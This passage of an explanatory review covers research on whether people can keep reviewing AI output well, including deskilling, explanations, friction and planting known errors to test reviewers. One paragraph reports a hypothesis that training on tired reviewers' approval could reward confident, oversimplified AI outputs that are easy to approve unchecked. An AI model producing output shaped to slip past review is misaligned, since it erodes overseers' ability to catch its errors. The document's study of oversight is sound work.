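Even with AI, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' own detection, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If the doctors' own detection did decline, some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI, because they compared examinations using AI with unaided ones by doctors whom AI had already made less effective.

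Even a real decline might not be a loss of skill. The doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such doctors' skills are unlikely to change much over a few months. They use this point to dismiss other trends over time, but it also makes rapid deskilling less plausible. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which in the formula would mainly lower the chance of examining the right spot.

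*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in a Norwegian trial. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
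| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that these doctors were no better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after using AI were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. By comparison, the Polish doctors' adjusted odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%.

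The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. This is only mildly reassuring for review, because people who review AI output at work usually keep using the AI.

The two teams also counted different growths. The Norwegian figures leave out polyps under 5 mm, while the Polish figures include small adenomas. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. If doctors had become worse only at finding tiny growths, the Norwegian figures might not have shown it.

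Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

Losing a skill does not always matter, because another method can sometimes replace it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. The equivalent for AI review would be another reliable way to catch the system's errors. Where a person is the only check on the system, that check is lost if the person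 loses the skill to review its output.

### Programmers who never learn

Newcomers may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors had before AI arrived, a problem called never-skilling. This problem is easier to study in an experiment, because researchers can give people something new to learn.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All knew Python, but none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

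Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which bear most directly on review because they ask people to identify and explain errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. They had not originally planned to compare question types, so this comparison is less certain than the overall result.

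Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had AI by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
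| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began by asking questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People in the first three rows scored about as well as those who worked without AI. The two people with the highest scores had let the assistant write the code, as had the four who averaged 39%, but the top two then asked questions about the code. Those who kept asking the assistant to check their code scored lowest and took longest, so relying on AI to check code may be a particularly poor way to learn to check it.

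These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The table therefore suggests ways of using AI that could preserve learning, but it doesn't show that telling people to adopt them would work.

The experiment also lasted little more than an hour. The programmers received a fixed payment and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than an employee who will have to maintain the code. But Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, which leave people even less to work out.

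Practising without AI may be hard to enforce. In an early pilot of the experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in a second pilot with stricter instructions.

### When people learn from AI

People can also learn from using AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-service workers whose AI assistant proposed replies. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more issues on average. They kept some of their gains when the system went down, which suggests that they had learned from the proposed replies, as people do from worked examples.

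To tell whether people have learned, researchers have to test them without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses this as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use and K₁ is what they can do unaided afterwards. Work produced with AI can improve while ΔK is zero or negative. Records of AI use show the work but not ΔK, so they can't settle whether a workforce is losing skill.

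The trials that Fan collects have mixed results. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 maths tutors in a trial of about a thousand high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, one group with a tutor did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Another group, whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and showed no clear loss on the exam.

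In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

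People can also build skill when an AI reviews their work. In a trial with 968 people, Kumar and colleagues had participants practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and the participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

People seem to learn when they still do the thinking, but Fan warns that the trials don't establish this, because researchers assigned people different tools rather than different amounts of thinking. Where people chose how to use a tool, those who chose well may already have been stronger learners. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Some may have asked for help because they were already slower.

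These results suggest that using AI doesn't always erode skill. They are less reassuring about review, because someone who learns a job from an AI system may also learn its mistakes. A customer-service worker who learned a wrong refund rule from the assistant can answer quickly during an outage, but won't object when the assistant suggests that rule again.

### Does weaker skill lead to weaker review?

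Few studies measure review skill itself. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas that doctors found without AI, and the learning trials mostly used exams or exercises. Even in debugging questions, people usually know that the code contains an error, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether there is one. None of these studies tested whether months of using an AI system changed how well people could tell its right outputs from its wrong ones.

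Two papers from 2026 nevertheless argue that AI use makes people worse reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. People who leave a task to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, question an answer or learn the subject. Beginners may never gain the expertise needed to step in.

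Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while someone overseeing an agent has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that doing it makes people worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite people's own reports of waning attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models. Neither measures how many of an agent's errors people catch.

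Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak review could make AI harder to review. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier for the next reviewer to approve without careful checking. The paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't test whether it is happening.

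Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort blog posts and Reddit discussions about code review, then built a theory from what practitioners had written. In the loop they describe, AI produces more code, so reviewers have less time for each change and read it less thoroughly. As a result, they learn less from reviewing and understand less of their own project. They also write less code themselves, and their programming skill declines. Both effects make them worse at the next review, which they also have to rush.

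Some practitioners in the same collection hold the opposite view, that reviewing AI-written code "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs." Both opinions are consistent with the theory, which predicts that thorough review builds skill and superficial review does not. But a reviewer who approves a subtle bug may never find out, so even thorough review may teach people less than practice with feedback would.

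Agarwal and colleagues call their theory a proposal that others still have to test. Their sources record what people say about code review, not what happens in it. Some come from early adopters or companies with products to sell, and some may have been written by AI. The theory is useful mainly because it makes testable claims, such as that programmers who spend less time coding become worse reviewers.

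The paper's own data from GitHub suggest that teams can break out of such a loop. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI agents' pull requests that the sampled projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. The figures show only whether somebody reviewed the code, and some trends reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. Still, if teams are reviewing more of what agents write, their members are getting more chances to practise reviewing.

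## Do explanations, confidence signals and added friction improve review?

Training takes place before a review, but designers can also change the review itself. Software can explain an AI system's answer, show how confident the system is, or make people wait or answer for themselves before they see its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which making doctors stop and think during a diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about reasoning errors beforehand.

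Each of these measures has worked in some experiments, but none works reliably. Explanations help when they make an error easy to see, but otherwise they can make a wrong answer more convincing. Confidence signals fail when the system reports high confidence in a wrong answer. Extra steps usually make people less likely to follow bad advice, but often make them less likely to follow good advice too.

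### Explanations can persuade

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan because the applicant missed three payments. The explanation makes it easier for a loan officer who knows that the applicant missed none to see that the recommendation is unsound. But an explanation for a wrong answer can also sound reasonable. Buçinca and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence rather than evaluating each explanation.

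Much of the early evidence for explanations came from tasks on which the AI was far more accurate than people, so people would have become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

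On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was 88% for people who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

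Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

A larger experiment shows that a fluent explanation can strongly influence people who know little about a subject. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether pictures showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 pictures with and without an AI prediction. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of explanation.

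| Shown with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map of the areas that influenced it | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures with the same diagnosis | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

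The kinds of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations mainly made people defer more to the AI. Only the written explanations did significantly more harm than showing the AI's confidence alone.

Written explanations still produced the largest gain in overall accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for confidence alone, because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would keep this advantage until the AI's error rate reached about 42%. But overall accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm about a harmless mole, even though a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

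The language model wrote reasons for a prediction that a different model had already made, so its explanation couldn't show how that model had gone wrong. In one case, the prediction was melanoma, but the mole was unusual-looking and harmless. The explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Such asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and a layperson looking at the picture would have seen some.

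Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming skin conditions from pictures. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that these doctors did best with the prediction alone and that wrong explanations did not mislead them. Medical students deferred more to wrong advice than the doctors did, which suggests that clinical experience helped. But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed.

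Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate when an AI system's predictions came with explanations than when they saw the predictions alone. The size of the gain was unrelated to their experience.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for such mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose between accepting an AI's answer and making the effort to check it or work out the answer themselves. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it.

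In one experiment, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, and others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The drawn route made no difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Further experiments supported the rest of the argument. Routes that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more than written directions such as "left, up, right" did. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being correct.

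Explanations had an unusually good chance of working in the mazes, because every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw that anyone could recognise. A language model's case for a wrong answer may contain no such flaw, but something outside the answer can also expose the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbot errors, reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Like the flow meter in the Berlin simulator, a source lets people check what the system told them, but only if they open it.

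### One kind of help, two kinds of task

Written explanations can be useless for one task and very helpful for another, according to three recent experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). All the participants were university students in science and engineering. Two experiments used visual puzzles in which people work out which pattern completes a grid of shapes, and the third used LSAT logic questions.

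In the first study, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

In the second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten puzzles. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right, and those with any form of AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heat map or the probability the AI gave to each option.

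Written explanations made a large difference on the logic questions. The AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six of the ten questions correctly, and each of the four groups had 20 students.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Gave the correct answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
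| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so greater deference can't explain the result. They were the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

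Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the text of the question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The experts' explanations may have helped less because they were at most two sentences long and supported whichever option the AI had chosen, even when it was wrong. But the AI model also differed between the visual puzzles and the logic questions, so the kind of task may not fully explain the difference in results. The groups were small, and the paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's errors, which may be a copying mistake.

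### When the confidence signal is wrong

A confidence signal can show reviewers where to look if the system is less confident about its wrong answers than its right ones. But on the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and students who saw its probabilities did no better overall than students who saw only its answers. They still rated their trust in this kind of help at 4.00 out of 5.

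The probabilities were more promising on the visual puzzles, where a specialised model produced them and often spread them over several options. Students who saw them corrected 37.5% of wrong answers, while students who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2%. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the two groups reviewed answers from different models.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever the model gave it a clearly higher probability than the next option, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, entirely because more right answers would have been accepted. The share of wrong answers corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the rule also accepts wrong answers that the model rates as clearly most probable.

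The experiment with coloured dots showed that people can learn to interpret a misleading confidence signal if they get quick feedback. Most reviewers don't get such feedback.

Software can highlight the doubtful parts of an answer instead of giving one confidence score for the whole. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such highlighting and two kinds of friction on 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad.

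For one group, the software highlighted words in red or pink according to the probability GPT-4o had assigned them when generating the text. The red threshold corresponds to a probability of about 37% and the pink one to about 61%. These probabilities measure the model's certainty about its wording, not about the facts. A model may assign a low probability to "large" in a true sentence because "big" would also fit, and a high probability to a false number.

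A second group saw a standard reminder to verify the information. A third group got the model's reasoning without its final answer, so they had to work out what it was recommending. The table shows the results on the LSAT questions when the model's advice disagreed with the person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′, calculated from these rates |
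|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| With the final answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both made people reject significantly more incorrect advice. They also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, though that could be chance. People liked highlighting least. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice, and said it made them less confident.

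The reminder looks best in the table, and Bo and colleagues conclude that it improved appropriate reliance on this task, but that conclusion is fragile. They measured appropriate reliance by dividing how often people followed right advice by how often they followed wrong advice. Across both tasks they made 12 of these comparisons with ordinary advice, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Even if none of the interventions had any effect, 12 independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time. The reminder did not clearly improve appropriate reliance in the jar task, where only leaving out the final number made a large difference. Leaving it out made people less willing to move towards good advice as well as bad, perhaps because the calculation seemed too much trouble.

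Other research gives little reason to expect general reminders to help much. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such reminders have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment they describe, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising, but there are few studies of them.

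### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing measures make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and gave an explanation. Its suggestions were right 75% of the time.

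Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
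| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When people were forced to think, their success rate on questions the AI got wrong more than tripled. But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. So forcing people to think probably led them to reject some good advice as well as bad, as Vasconcelos and colleagues also note about this experiment.

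People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower for preference and trust, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who rated an interface higher for trust and preference tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong. A company that chose its review software by user satisfaction could therefore end up with software that lets more errors through.

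Cognitive forcing helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high, but only from 3% to 6% among those who scored low, an increase that could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier step of finding the right ingredient. This suggests that forcing can get most people to look again, but that those who dislike mental effort may stop once they find the obvious problem.

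### Who judges first

Asking people for their own answer first has an advantage over a simple delay, because it gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. In the skin disease experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people either to judge each picture before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see the suggestion first. Both laypeople and doctors did worse on the pictures the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first.

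Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's account of the study, adds that the doctors, who otherwise resisted wrong explanations, deferred most strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Zewe quotes Orson Xu, the lead author, as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. A doctor who reads the AI's reasoning before forming a diagnosis has none of their own to check it against.

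People in both groups made two decisions about each picture. Those who saw the AI's suggestion first then had to reconsider with it hidden. Reconsidering therefore doesn't seem to undo the influence of seeing the AI's suggestion first.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer also has a drawback, because people may hold on to a wrong answer of their own, as they often did in the data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Whether people switch seems to depend on their confidence. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues with 27 students, participants switched to a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. This makes sense only if people tend to be more confident when they are right.

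Writing a full answer before seeing the AI's is also impractical for much of what people now use AI for. A programmer who had to write every function first would gain little from the AI. Several researchers have therefore looked for shorter tasks that still make people think.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now present a plan before or with the finished work, and a reviewer can find a misunderstanding there without reading a long draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short questions about the plan help reviewers. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five work tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the tasks contained planted errors.

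One group picked out the assumptions behind each step of the plan, with one false option among the choices. Another said how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions. People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude from this that the questions about assumptions worked best. But neither group differed significantly from the people who had no questions, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add questions.

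The result is harder to interpret because it conflicts with the paper's further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. As published, the two sets of results can't both be right. The assumptions group was the most accurate of the four in the unadjusted data but the least accurate in the adjusted analysis, where its odds of a correct judgement were less than half those of people given no questions. People also appear more accurate on flawed drafts in the adjusted analysis, but less accurate on them in the unadjusted data. One possible reason is that right and wrong judgements were swapped in the adjusted analysis, in which case it would strongly support the assumptions questions.

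Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although those were associated with the most overreliance, so self-ratings again look like a poor guide to what improves review. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which adding friction, by making people read the source, highlight parts of it or draft their own text first, may have increased automation bias.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

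A reviewer can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Blanchard and colleagues point out that nearly all experiments measure whether people rely on the answer, but fewer directly measure whether they doubt or check it, so researchers often have to infer this. A study of teaching videos measured separately whether people noticed errors and whether they changed their own judgements.

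In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some scores by at least two points, and the analysis covers 26 of these planted errors. The instructions warned that the system could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

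The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. So they could tell correct scores from wrong ones to a useful degree, but they missed most of the errors. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They also caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 55% of the scores that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

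The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% of cases with correct scores. Dong and colleagues describe this as recognising problems without necessarily revising. But when the error was planted, keeping their own rating was usually right, because the experts had formed it before they saw the false score. The figures imply that only about 11 of 312 ratings moved towards a planted error, so even an expert who missed the error was unlikely to be misled by it.

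Reluctance to change a rating is a problem when the AI is right and the expert is wrong. One video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they watched the video without the AI, but the AI flagged the mistake. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error did fall from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw them. No comparison group rated the videos twice without seeing the AI's scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

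In this study, an expert who did nothing kept their own judgement. But someone who reviews an AI-written report at work usually has no judgement of their own on record. If they do nothing, the report goes out as the AI wrote it, even if they have doubts about it.

### How long does friction work?

The experiments on friction were short. Participants in the meal experiment answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, and those who estimated jellybeans typically finished in under ten minutes. Ghosh and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour and covered five tasks. A warning that makes people stop during a short session may have no effect after they have seen hundreds of answers.

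Bo and colleagues expect their reminder to wear off, much as people with alarm fatigue learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. They suggest that the reminder may work best for new or occasional users. *Who Does What?* mentions similar "alert fatigue" among doctors. Permission requests in Anthropic's coding agent also add friction, and testers refused a dangerous command less often late in a session.

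Habituation to warnings is partly a failure of attention and partly reasonable learning. How much attention a warning deserves depends on how often it is right:

share of warnings that are right = (e × h) / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs that carry a warning, and f is the share of right outputs that carry one. Suppose software puts warnings on 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones.

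| Outputs that are wrong | Warnings that are right, if software flags selected outputs | Warnings that are right, if every output carries one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 1% | about 6% | 1% |

When 10% of outputs are wrong, a person who checks each flagged output finds an error four times in ten, which is a good reason to keep checking. If the AI improves until only 1% are wrong, the same flagging software produces about 16 false alarms for every real one, and people will probably start to ignore it. A reminder on every output is worse in both cases because it doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

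Bo and colleagues suggest showing warnings only where errors are particularly common, or working them into the conversation so that they are less repetitive. Limiting warnings to error-prone areas would make each one more likely to be right. Making them less repetitive might keep people's attention for longer, but wouldn't make them more accurate.

Other kinds of friction can lose their effect in different ways. A person who at first uses a 30-second wait to think about the answer may use it to read email a year later. Someone who must answer before seeing the AI's answer can type anything to move on. Questions about a plan's assumptions are harder to get through without reading, because one of the options is false and the software can record who chooses it.

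All these measures also take time, and people have more reason to avoid them as the number of outputs grows. A 30-second wait on each of 200 outputs a day adds an hour and 40 minutes of work, but limiting the wait to the ten outputs that could do the most damage reduces that to five minutes.

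## What can an organisation do to keep review working?

People may review AI output for years after their training ends. An organisation can keep testing its reviewers, ask them to explain work they have approved, limit how much they review and give them regular practice without AI. One way to test reviewers is to plant known errors, which airports have done for a long time. Most of the other measures are proposals that nobody seems to have tested on people who review AI output at work.

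### Planted threats in airport bags

Airport security officers look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that many airports use to deal with this, called threat image projection. Software adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to some of the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them.

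An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added a fake one to the image of the bag. If it had, the officer checks the image again with the fake threat removed. If it hadn't, staff inspect the bag further. Officers who miss a fake threat also get a message, according to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

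Planting threats lets an organisation measure how many of them officers catch. It also makes threats more common, which should help officers catch them, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Buser and colleagues tested how well the technique measures detection. They analysed about 1.2 million planted threats that 728 officers saw at one European airport over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more planted threats did better in the covert tests. An officer whose catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

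In the study, officers caught more planted threats as the years went by. But they may have come to recognise the stored images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. The study also had no comparison group working without planted threats, so it doesn't show that planting them makes officers better at their job.

Planted threats were also easier to find than the real items in the covert tests, so an officer who catches 90% of planted threats probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones. Some planted threats look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the laptop, watch and belt around it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a test in which 83 officers viewed 600 images and found threats with this kind of flaw easier to spot. About one image in six was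 affected. Without the flaw, officers would miss an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%, so the effect on the overall figure is small.

### Seeding errors in AI output

The same method could work for AI output. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work of AI agents and giving a break, different work or more training to reviewers who miss them. Several of the experiments described earlier used planted errors to measure review once, but there seems to be no published trial of whether planting them continually keeps reviewers alert.

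Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' records. Software copies a summary and deletes a penicillin allergy from the copy. The reviewer sees the copy and approves, corrects or rejects it. The software immediately shows the reviewer the planted error, destroys the copy and presents the original summary for ordinary review. It must keep the altered copy out of the patient's record, even if the reviewer approves it or the program crashes. For code, the altered version should stay in a separate copy of the project that nobody can release.

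The most realistic seeds are mistakes the AI has made in real work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects in AI-generated work, what kind of human review the work had received and how long each defect took to find. This record would contain errors that got past a reviewer, which are better seeds than obvious typos. The seeds should include omissions as well as false statements, because the students in the Berlin experiments checked more carefully only for the kind of failure they had encountered.

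Reviewers will also report errors that the software didn't plant. Buser and colleagues warn that security officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they see a message that it contains no planted threat. When a reviewer reports an error that wasn't planted, the message they see should therefore state that the error may be real and needs checking.

An invented example shows how many seeded errors an organisation needs. Each reviewer in a team of 20 sees 50 seeded errors. One reviewer catches 30 of their 50, and the whole team catches 600 of 1,000.

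| | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer (30 of 50) | 60% | about 46% to 72% |
| The whole team (600 of 1,000) | 60% | about 57% to 63% |

If the single reviewer caught only 25 of the next 50, the drop could easily be due to chance. A change of a few points is too small to detect in one person's results, but the team's results could show a change of about five. If 3% of outputs contain a seed, a reviewer also has to review about 1,700 outputs to reach 50 seeds, which is two months' work at 40 a day.

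Buser and colleagues had the same problem at the airport. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between officers instead of luck. In the first six months, 93 planted threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7. A standard formula predicts what happens when the number of threats is multiplied by k:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

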